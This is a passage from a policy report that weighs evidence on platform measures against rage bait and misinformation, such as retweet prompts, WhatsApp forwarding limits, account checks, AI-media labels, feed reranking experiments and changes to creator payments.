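### An extra step before retweeting

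On 20 October 2020, two weeks before the US presidential election, Twitter changed its retweet button for everyone so that pressing it opened a box inviting them to add a comment, which would turn the retweet into a quote tweet. Twitter hoped this would make people think about what they were sharing.

Few people added much comment of their own. Twitter's *2020 election update* (2020) reports that retweets fell by 23% and quote tweets rose by 26%, while the combined total fell by 20%. These figures imply that quote tweets made up only about 6% of the total beforehand, so for every 1,000 earlier shares, about 216 retweets disappeared and about 16 quote tweets were added. Of the additional quote tweets, 45% contained a single word. Twitter restored the old button in December.

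The change therefore made sharing harder but didn't get people to reflect. *Sharing News Left and Right* (Ershov and Morales, 2024) examined more than 160,000 tweets by American news outlets and found that retweets fell by over 15% on average. Retweets of outlets with a poor record for accuracy fell no more than those of reliable outlets, and perhaps less. Visits to the outlets' own websites also fell.

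Retweets fell by about 20% for liberal outlets but only 5% for conservative ones, apparently because conservative users were more likely to ignore the prompt. Ershov and Morales also found that college football teams lost fewer retweets if their college was in a mostly Republican county. This makes the news of those weeks a less likely explanation for the difference, though a before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized test.

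A platform that adds the same obstacle for everyone can thus favor one side, which gives provocateurs a grievance to exploit. An extra tap is also presumably least likely to stop the people most determined to spread a message.

### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

WhatsApp has gone further by limiting how many chats a user can forward a message to at a time. In 2018 it set the limit at five chats for users in India, and it later extended this limit worldwide. In April 2020 it lowered the limit to one chat for messages that had already passed through a chain of five or more forwards.

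#### What the company observed

Total forwards fell by 25% worldwide after WhatsApp limited forwarding to five chats, according to Meta's *Keeping WhatsApp Personal and Private* (2020). Two weeks after introducing a one-chat limit, the company announced a 70% drop in highly forwarded messages, according to TNW's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020).

Both figures come from the company and compare before and after a change, with no control group. The second comparison covers the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, when forwarding had risen sharply and might have dropped again anyway. NDTV points out that people can get around the limit by copying and pasting the text into other chats. A pasted message presumably counts as a new one, so the number of highly forwarded messages could fall further than the number of people who read them.

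Because WhatsApp encrypts messages, the company can't count how many of the missing forwards were false or hateful. Researchers have instead asked users to donate their messages. In data from India and Brazil described in *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024), highly forwarded messages were about 1% of the total. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,391 such messages from 2023 and 2024, donated by men in an Indian village, university students in Indonesia and a mixed group of Colombians. Misinformation made up over 25% of the Indian messages, 30% of the Indonesian and 10% of the Colombian, and in India it often came with hate speech against Muslims. Group members almost never corrected the misinformation.

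These messages spread despite the limits, so the limits don't keep hateful falsehoods from going viral. The donations came from only 180 people, and there is no matching sample from before 2018, so the donations can't show whether the limits reduced misinformation's share of viral messages.

#### What a model predicts

de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, simulated the five-chat limit using real networks of public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. One simulated user posts a message to a limited number of groups. Every member of those groups sees it, and each has some chance of forwarding it to more groups under the same limit. The process repeats until the message dies out or has reached everyone.

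Limiting forwards to five groups instead of 256 slowed the spread at least tenfold, but a very appealing message still reached the whole network. A delay can be enough if people lose interest in the meantime. In the real data, 80% of images circulated for no more than two days.

The number of groups to which people can forward a message can determine whether it spreads or dies out. Suppose groups have 30 members and 1 in 50 people who see a message forwards it to as many groups as the limit allows. With a limit of five, each forwarder reaches 150 people, three of whom forward it again, so the message triples its reach at every step. With a limit of one, each forwarder reaches 30 people, and on average 0.6 of them forward it, so the message dies out. But if a message is so infuriating that 1 in 10 people forwards it, each forwarder leads to three more even with a limit of one, and the message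 keeps spreading. Forwarding limits are therefore least effective against the most infuriating messages, which are the ones provocateurs try hardest to make.

### Removing reshares from Facebook

In the largest experiment on resharing, researchers from universities and Meta, Facebook's owner, removed reshared posts from participants' Facebook feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. Reshares ordinarily make up about a quarter of the posts people see on Facebook, according to R Street Institute's *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?*.

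Participants whose feeds had no reshared posts saw less political news, and the share of their feed from untrustworthy sources fell by nearly a third. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that content from politically moderate sources rose from 22.6% to 26.2% of the feed, while content from both like-minded and opposing sources fell slightly. Participants also clicked fewer links to highly partisan news sites. They spent about 5% less time on Facebook than the control group and didn't clearly move to other platforms.

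Removing reshared content did not detectably change affective polarization, polarization on issues, trust in the media or support for political violence. But participants, who had lost reliable news along with the junk, knew less about recent news. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) quotes the study's independent observer, Michael Wagner, who wrote that "removing reshared content reduced political knowledge".

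The experiment is a better test of a feed without reshares than of a limit on resharing. It changed only the participants' feeds, so politicians and publishers still had an incentive to write posts that people would reshare. A limit on the whole platform could weaken that incentive. WhatsApp and Twitter have both imposed one, but neither published any measurement of how users felt about each other afterward.

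### Obstacles for automated accounts

Limits on sharing treat all accounts alike. Other measures are meant to make fake accounts more expensive to run or easier to recognize, and the imagined campaign from earlier gives an idea of how much they could achieve. In that example, AI cut the cost of writing each post by about 26 cents, and each account lasted for 20 posts. The table shows the account cost per post if accounts become more expensive or the platform suspends them sooner.

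| Price of an account | Cost per post if it lasts 20 posts | Cost per post if it lasts 5 posts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents, the average price of a confirmation code for X | 0.5 cents | 2 cents |
| $1.02, the average price of a code for WhatsApp | 5.1 cents | 20.4 cents |
| $5, an invented price under stricter checks | 25 cents | $1 |

If each account cost slightly over $5, the operator would lose everything that AI had saved on writing, even if accounts still lasted 20 posts. If accounts lasted only 5 posts, a price of about $1.30 would be enough. Checks at sign-up and quick suspensions therefore reinforce each other. Platforms are currently slow to act, as the NATO center's test with bought engagement showed.

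#### Posting limits

A cap on posts per day forces an operator to spread the work over more accounts. It would hinder someone who floods a platform from a few accounts, or a system that tests thousands of versions of a message. But many networks already post slowly. The accounts that Alethea found on X averaged about one post a day each, so a cap that ordinary people could tolerate would not affect them. The Telegram network replied in bursts, but it had hundreds of accounts to spread the replies across.

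Strict daily caps would mostly inconvenience heavy users, such as reporters covering a live event. A platform could instead limit how many replies a post can receive from new accounts in its first hour. This would make it harder to assemble a sudden crowd of fake commenters, but it would also shut out real newcomers during breaking news. No platform seems to have published a randomized test of either limit against influence operations.

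#### Identity and personhood checks

A phone code is a weak identity check, as the prices in the table show. A platform could instead ask for a passport, a driver's license, or proof of personhood, which is a digital credential showing that the holder is a unique human without revealing who they are. Any of these would make it expensive to run hundreds of accounts, because the operator would have to forge credentials or rent them from real people.

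These checks wouldn't stop a provocateur who is willing to use one real identity. The man in Pakistan with the anti-Muslim Facebook page is a real person, and so are the paid actors on YouTube. Someone with a valid credential can also let software write every post.

In the best-known national trial, South Korea required large websites from 2007 to verify the identity of people who posted comments. The country's Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012, partly because it saw no significant fall in illegal posts. This gives little reason to expect identity checks to make comments more civil. The rule was aimed at abusive comments by real people, so it is weaker evidence about foreign networks of fake accounts.

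Identity checks are hardest on people who need anonymity, such as dissidents, whistleblowers and anyone hiding from a violent former partner. Platforms that store identity documents also attract thieves. In 2011, hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of two South Korean sites run by the same company. A personhood credential would expose less, but it could lock out people without the right phone or documents.

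#### Location labels

In November 2025, X began to show the country or region where it believes an account is based. Users soon found accounts that posed as American patriots but appeared to be in South Asia, Africa or eastern Europe. A label like this could have shown followers of the "Great British People" page that its owners weren't in Yorkshire.

An operator can disguise an account's location by routing traffic through a server in the target country, for a modest monthly fee. Doing this is little trouble for a government, but it could be a nuisance for someone running hundreds of accounts that must each look separate. At launch, the label also appeared only on an account's profile, so people who just scrolled past its posts would not have seen it.

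The discoveries of November 2025 show that location labels can help users and journalists expose an account. There seems to be no published measurement of whether exposed accounts lost followers or whether readers reacted less angrily to their posts. Wrong labels could do harm, because a real American who is traveling or uses privacy software may appear to be abroad, which gives opponents an excuse to dismiss that person as a foreign troll. Even a correct label can reveal where a dissident in exile is.

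#### Labels on AI-made media

Platforms can label AI-made images and video when the maker declares them, when the file contains a hidden mark from the software that produced it, or when a detector flags them. A provocateur can leave the video undeclared, use software that adds no mark, remove the mark by filming the screen, or hire real performers, as the YouTube network did.

Labels might calm people down, since participants in the Stanford experiments felt less animosity when they attributed an opposing message to an AI. But those messages argued for policies, and a viewer may respond differently to a video of children being taught to pray. A useful experiment would show people the same piece of rage bait with and without a label and measure belief, sharing and feelings about the group it attacks, because a label could change belief without changing the other two.

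Labels can also harm honest users. People who use AI to add subtitles or clean up a recording may find a warning on genuine footage, and provocateurs can report real evidence of wrongdoing as fake. If platforms label most AI-made videos but miss some, viewers may assume that any video without a label is real. A real video with a malicious caption, like the one of London's mayor at a Ramadan meal, would not get a label.

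## Does changing what platforms promote and pay for work?

Changing which posts a feed promotes can make people slightly less hostile to the other party. The best evidence comes from a six-month experiment on three platforms. Putting feeds in chronological order had no measurable effect on polarization. Ending payments for rage bait should discourage people who post it for money, but platforms mostly report how many accounts they have punished, which doesn't show whether users see less rage bait.

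### How to rerank a feed

A platform can change a feed by changing how it scores posts. Stray and colleagues tested two scores that use Perspective, a set of Google programs that rate the language of a post. The first score is the average of six "bridging" ratings, for reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. The second subtracts points for manipulative and abusive language:

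score = bridging − ½ × manipulation − ½ × abuse

Suppose posts are rated from 0 to 1 for bridging, manipulation and abuse. A mother's post about her son's school trip to a mosque gets 0.6, 0.1 and 0. A long, carefully argued attack on Muslims gets 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4. Scoring on bridging alone puts the two posts close together, at 0.6 and 0.5. Subtracting half of each post's manipulation and abuse ratings gives the mother's post 0.55 and the attack −0.1, which would move the attack far down the feed.

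The second score penalizes moral outrage only lightly. Outrage alone can take at most 0.06 points off a post's score, while stereotyping a group can take off 0.17. A furious complaint about a real injustice could therefore still rank fairly high.

Another approach is to promote posts that both sides would value. For another ranker in the experiment, a language model estimated how valuable the average Democrat and the average Republican would find each post, on a scale from 1 to 5. The lower of the two numbers became the post's score. A post that delights one party and disgusts the other might get a 5 and a 1, so it would score 1 and rank below a post that gets a 3 for both parties. X uses a similar principle to decide which Community Notes, corrections written by users, to show.

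All these programs analyze text, so in the experiment they left videos and photos without a caption where the platform had put them. The fake classroom clip would also have kept its place if someone had posted it without a caption.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray and colleagues held a contest for ranking ideas, chose three of the entries and added the two Perspective scores. Participants installed a browser extension that changed their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025, a period that included the US presidential election. The analysis covered 9,386 people. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of the five rankers or to a control group with ordinary feeds:

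- Uprank Bridging sorted posts and comments by the first score.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic sorted them by the second.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that defy expectations, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
- Diverse Approval replaced posts about politics and social issues with ones that the language model expected both parties to value.
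- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics, up to 15% of the feed.

Across all five rankers, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD. This measure combined the feeling thermometer with questions about having friends in each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40.

| Ranker | Affective polarization (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
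|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Bold figures are statistically significant. Only two rankers clearly reduced polarization individually, and the experiment was too small to show which ranker was best. Promoting bridging posts seemed to work better when the ranker also demoted abuse and outrage, but chance could explain the difference.

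All five estimates point toward less polarization, but they are not independent, because the researchers compared every ranker with the same control group. If polarization rose in that group by chance, all five rankers would appear to reduce it.

The overall result is also barely distinguishable from zero. Its margin of error runs from 0.003 to 0.05 SD, and the 1.5-degree change on the thermometer falls slightly short of the usual standard for significance. The study had ten planned main outcomes, and at least one would show a result this strong about a fifth of the time even if the rankers had no effect on any of them. Chance is a less likely explanation because Piccardi and colleagues also reduced hostility by reordering feeds.

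The two experiments are not exactly comparable, though. Piccardi and colleagues found that people rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer. The 1.5-degree change in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge seems to combine warming toward the other party with about as much cooling toward people's own. If so, people warmed toward the other party by about 0.7 degrees, a third of what Piccardi and colleagues found.

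Stray and colleagues point out that affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades, so 1.5 degrees equals two and a half years of the rise. If the gap kept growing at that rate after a one-time drop of 1.5 degrees, it would return to its old level in two and a half years, though it would still be 1.5 degrees narrower than it would have been without the drop.

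The rankers had no detectable effect on support for partisan violence, how violent people thought their opponents were, empathy with the other party, or well-being. They didn't improve knowledge of the news either, even when they added news to the feed. People became slightly more trusting of others in general, by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

#### Dropout, phones and creators

About 17,000 people installed the extension, but many soon removed it. The 9,386 in the analysis had kept it for at least a week, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey in January 2025. Dropout probably didn't create the result, because people left the control group and the other groups at similar rates. But it does make it less certain that the result applies to everyone. Recruiters had to screen more than 250,000 people to find these volunteers, who leaned Democratic and were willing to let researchers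 record their feeds.

Dropout also weakens the evidence that the effect lasts. The estimate combines a survey from the week before the election with the January survey, and about 60% of the answers came from the pre-election survey. At that point, three of the rankers had been running for about a month on X and Reddit and only one or two weeks on Facebook. Stray and colleagues argue that six months is long enough for people to get used to a new feed, but much of their evidence was collected well before six months had passed. Still, a platform can leave a new ranking system in place, whereas the larger effect of a single depolarizing video or message soon fades.

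The extension worked only in a desktop browser, and people do most of their scrolling on phones. Participants averaged about five and a half minutes a day on desktop Facebook and three on desktop X. They could still see their usual feeds on their phones, so a change that covered both might have a larger effect. The effect may also depend on whether people already use X. Among participants who hadn't used it before the experiment, the estimated fall in polarization was only 0.015 SD, which was not significant.

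Like the earlier feed experiments, this one left creators' incentives unchanged. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* argues that journalists and politicians might write differently if a whole platform adopted such a ranker. That is plausible for people who want a large audience, but some provocateurs enjoy the anger itself. *Spiral of Silence* (2025), a theoretical model of content moderation, finds that toxic users who value negative engagement produce more toxic content. Such users may keep posting to a smaller audience as long as someone responds.

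Several members of the team are now building ranking software for Bluesky, a social network that lets users choose among feeds made by other people. That will put bridging feeds into ordinary use, including on phones. But the people who choose a calmer feed may be those who least need one, so comparing them with other users won't isolate the feed's effect.

### What a calmer feed costs

Platforms that earn money from advertising want people to stay, and earlier research found that hiding toxic posts makes people spend less time there. Stray and colleagues report more mixed results. Participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The increase on X is about a tenth of the time participants spent there on a desktop.

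These overall figures may not describe all five rankers. They are almost identical to the figures for the two Perspective rankers combined, and a simple average of the five results for X gives an increase of only 0.13 minutes. Diverse Approval cut time on X by half a minute a day. The experiment shows that a ranker can reduce polarization without reducing the time people spend on X, but not that platforms can promote bridging content in general without losing some of that time.

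Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 SD on an index of questions such as whether they had learned something useful or had seen something bad for the world. The rankers Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of the decline. News is often depressing, and both rankers added posts from accounts that people hadn't chosen to follow. The ranker Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic only reordered posts already in the feed. It reduced polarization about as much as Add News did, without a clear effect on experiences.

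Hiding posts altogether may do more harm. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) used an extension to hide toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit from some of their 664 participants, chosen at random, for six weeks. These users' symptoms of anxiety and depression got worse by 0.15 SD, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding an equal number of random posts had no such effect, so the harm wasn't just due to seeing fewer posts.

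The most likely explanation is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 SD. People can still learn what their friends are arguing about from a friend's rude post, and most of the hidden political posts with a clear side came from the participant's own side. The effect was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users. A platform could therefore demote abuse by large accounts more strictly than abuse by friends, which would also fit a campaign against professional rage bait. The finding needs to be replicated, because the sample was small and Stray and colleagues found no change in well-being among far more people. However, they mostly reordered or replaced posts and did not try to remove everything toxic.

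Another possible drawback is that the people who most like toxic content will leave. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), a large experiment on a social media platform, a change to the algorithm led people to share fewer toxic posts, mainly because they viewed fewer posts of any kind. This was especially true of the users most drawn to toxic content. Their tastes changed much less, so they may have looked for the same material elsewhere.

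### Back to chronological order

A chronological feed removes the algorithmic boost for provocative posts without anyone having to decide which posts are good. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, tested this kind of feed on Facebook and Instagram for three months around the 2020 US election. People with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms. According to Iyer, some of them spent more time on TikTok and YouTube.

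With a chronological feed on Facebook, people saw almost half as much uncivil content as before, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Affective polarization, issue polarization, political knowledge and voter turnout did not change detectably. Chronological order is an imprecise way to reduce outrage because it favors whoever posts most often, and an operator with AI can post all day at almost no cost.

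However, the comparison group's feed was unusual. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the experiment, some of them to suppress false claims about election fraud. It also reports that, in a separate set of Facebook data, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% around that time.

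The emergency changes affect how the chronological feed compares with the algorithmic one. Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed. If the emergency changes had reduced such content in the algorithmic feed by 24% throughout the experiment, the difference without them would have been about 22%, roughly half as large. This estimate is rough because the changes didn't cover the whole period and the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently. The changes may also have made the algorithmic feed less divisive, leaving less room for the chronological feed to improve on it.

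*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a related experiment in which researchers showed some of 23,377 users about a third fewer posts from politically like-minded friends, groups and pages. These users saw less uncivil language, but their affective polarization did not change measurably. Like the test that removed reshares, these experiments changed feeds by date or source. Most of the feeds that did reduce hostility sorted posts by content, so content may matter more than date or source.

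These experiments also left creators' incentives unchanged, as *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* notes about the chronological test.

### What Facebook's angry reaction was worth

Facebook has changed its ranking for everyone, which could affect creators too. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* used internal documents to show that in 2017 Facebook's algorithm began to give an emoji reaction five times the weight of a like. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* argues that the article's emphasis on anger is misleading, because "love", "haha", "wow" and "sad" got the same extra weight. But giving all these reactions extra weight still helps provocateurs, since anger is easy to produce on purpose.

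A year after the change, Facebook's researchers found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain low-quality news, misinformation and toxic political content, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. The company lowered the weight of angry reactions in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists then found that users were getting less misinformation, "disturbing" content and graphic violence, Nieman Lab reports. Cutting the weight to zero did not affect engagement, according to a blog post, *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*.

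This is encouraging, because Facebook made the change for all its users and it seems to have harmed the company little. But the findings come from leaked internal research that outsiders can't check, and they cover what people saw rather than how they felt about opponents. Comments from angry people also still counted, so a provocateur who had relied on the angry button could instead ask a question that made people want to answer.

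Demoting harmful posts after scoring them was less effective. Facebook could cut a harmful post's score in half, but a few posts had scores of up to a billion, and half of that is still enough to put a post at the top of a feed. Taking away the points that a post earns from anger avoids this problem because the post never builds up such a high score.

### Changing what people see or how they react

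Prebunking and accuracy prompts try to change how people react to a post, while ranking changes whether they see it. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, compared the two approaches in a simulation. They used data on retweets of Italian politicians, parties and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. For each user and each of these accounts, their model calculates:

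expected retweets = posts the user sees × share of those posts from the account × chance of retweeting each one

Suppose a woman sees 200 posts in a month, 40 of them from a hostile newspaper, and retweets one in ten of the newspaper's posts, or 4 in total. If a prebunking video makes her a tenth less likely to retweet each one, the expected number falls to 3.6. If the platform instead halves the newspaper's share of her feed, the expected number falls to 2, and she sees 20 more posts from other accounts.

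The researchers fitted the model to each month's data, then changed its settings to simulate four remedies. They measured attention diversity as the fraction of accounts that effectively hold a user's attention, and segregation as the extent to which the accounts' audiences split into groups with little overlap.

| Remedy, applied to all users | Retweets per user each month | Attention diversity | Segregation |
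|---|---|---|---|
| Prebunking | −1.6 | −0.001 | No clear change |
| Accuracy prompts | −0.3 | −0.0002 | No clear change |
| Chronological feed | −1.5 | +0.012 | −0.11 |
| New ranking designed with the model | +3.8 | +0.001 | −0.01 |

The chronological feed made audiences overlap more in every simulation, and in 86% of simulations when only a tenth of users had it. The new ranking gave less of an advantage to accounts that post constantly and relied less on the tastes of similar users. It increased retweets, but its effects on diversity and segregation were about a tenth as large as those of the chronological feed.

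Pisani and colleagues conclude that, among these remedies, changing what people see improves the structure of a debate more than changing how they react. But the comparison gives ranking changes an advantage, because they applied to all 583 accounts, while prebunking and accuracy prompts applied only to the 99 that were untrustworthy sources. The researchers also had to assume that the effect of a YouTube video carries over to Twitter, lasts a month and reduces retweeting in proportion.

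Other assumptions limit what the model can show about any remedy. Users never retweet an account that they didn't retweet the month before, and politicians and news outlets post exactly as they did in reality. The data cover only people who retweeted at least once a month for a year, and they may respond differently from casual users. The model also leaves out emotions, so two hostile groups that started retweeting each other's newspapers would count as less segregated, even if they did it only to mock the articles.

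### Paying for anger

Ranking determines how many people see rage bait, and platforms can make it profitable by paying creators for that attention. In 2023 X began sharing revenue from ads shown among the replies to a creator's posts, so a post could earn more by starting a long argument. In late 2024 it switched to paying creators for engagement from its paying subscribers, but under both systems an angry reply could earn a creator as much as a friendly one.

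Bertaglia, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2024) found in *The Monetisation of Toxicity* that toxic comments on controversial YouTube videos were associated with more engagement but less monetization. Some creators monetized extensively despite very toxic comments. The study identified monetization from web links and keywords, which are better evidence of things like sponsors and shops than of what YouTube itself pays. The result may be because sponsors avoid angry audiences, or because creators with something to sell avoid making people angry.

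Paying less for rage bait is less likely to discourage it when it is cheap to make. Suppose a platform pays $2 per thousand views. The YouTube network that attacked Democrats paid hosts $26 per video, which would take 13,000 views to earn back. A video with an AI narrator that costs $1 to make would need only 500. If the platform halved its payments, those numbers would rise to 26,000 and 1,000. The first channel might close, but the second could still make money from a very small audience. Platforms would have to stop paying such channels completely, and do so before a new account could earn back its costs.

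#### New rules on mass-produced content

In July 2025 YouTube clarified that mass-produced and repetitive videos can't earn money, and renamed its rule against "repetitious content" a rule against "inauthentic content". YouTube still allows creators to use AI. The same month, Facebook said that accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's material would temporarily lose payments and reach. In March 2026, during the Iran war, X announced that creators who posted AI-made videos of armed conflict without saying so would lose their share of revenue for 90 days, and permanently if they did it again.

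These rules apply to how people make a video or whether they label it, not to whether it is meant to anger anyone. Moderators therefore don't have to judge whose anger is legitimate, but the rules don't cover a lot of rage bait. Someone can write an original insult by hand, or label a fake war video, and still enrage viewers. The paid performers on YouTube were real people, although their scripts apparently weren't original.

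In 2026, well after Facebook announced its rule, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on the earnings of the man in Pakistan who reposted other people's videos on his anti-Muslim page. The rule might seem to apply to him. His case shows that someone with a clear commercial motive could still earn money from such a page, but it doesn't show how often the rule fails.

Platforms enforce their rules on a large scale. Facebook said it had acted against about 500,000 accounts for spam or fake engagement in the first half of 2025, including by cutting their reach and stopping payments. But YouTube closed the paid performers' channels only after Semafor exposed them. By then the channels' owners could have earned most of what they were going to earn.

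Counts of closed accounts are also a poor measure of how much rage bait remains, because an operator can open or buy new ones. TikTok's main payment program requires 10,000 followers, which helps explain why the makers of fake protest videos could sell accounts that already had an audience. A platform could address this by requiring an account to qualify again after it gets a new owner.

Platforms could also test whether payments affect what creators post. They could stop counting angry replies toward the earnings of a random half of creators, then compare what the two groups post over the next few months. Unlike an experiment on viewers' feeds, this would show how creators respond to incentives. If the creators who were no longer paid for angry replies started posting something else, the platform would have a good reason to change the formula for everyone.

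### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict what someone wants to see. This can be a chronological feed. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop switching Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram back to a profiled feed after they had chosen one without profiling. Guess and colleagues found no effect on polarization from a chronological feed, so the option gives users more control but may not make them less hostile.

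A second duty, which could have more effect on outrage, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks" to public debate, including risks from their ranking systems. Regulators could ask why a platform that knows about measures such as bridging scores or ignoring angry reactions hasn't tried them, although the Act doesn't require these measures. The Act has no specific rule on what platforms may pay creators for, but payments that reward fake protests could count as a risk that platforms must address.

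The European Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million for X in December 2025, concerned paid verification badges, the platform's archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data, not ranking. In January 2026 the Commission extended a separate investigation to X's handling of risks from its ranking system. Without access to data, outsiders can't tell whether a platform's changes to ranking reduce the amount of rage bait people see. Pisani and colleagues note that enforcement of the Act's rules on data access has been slow.
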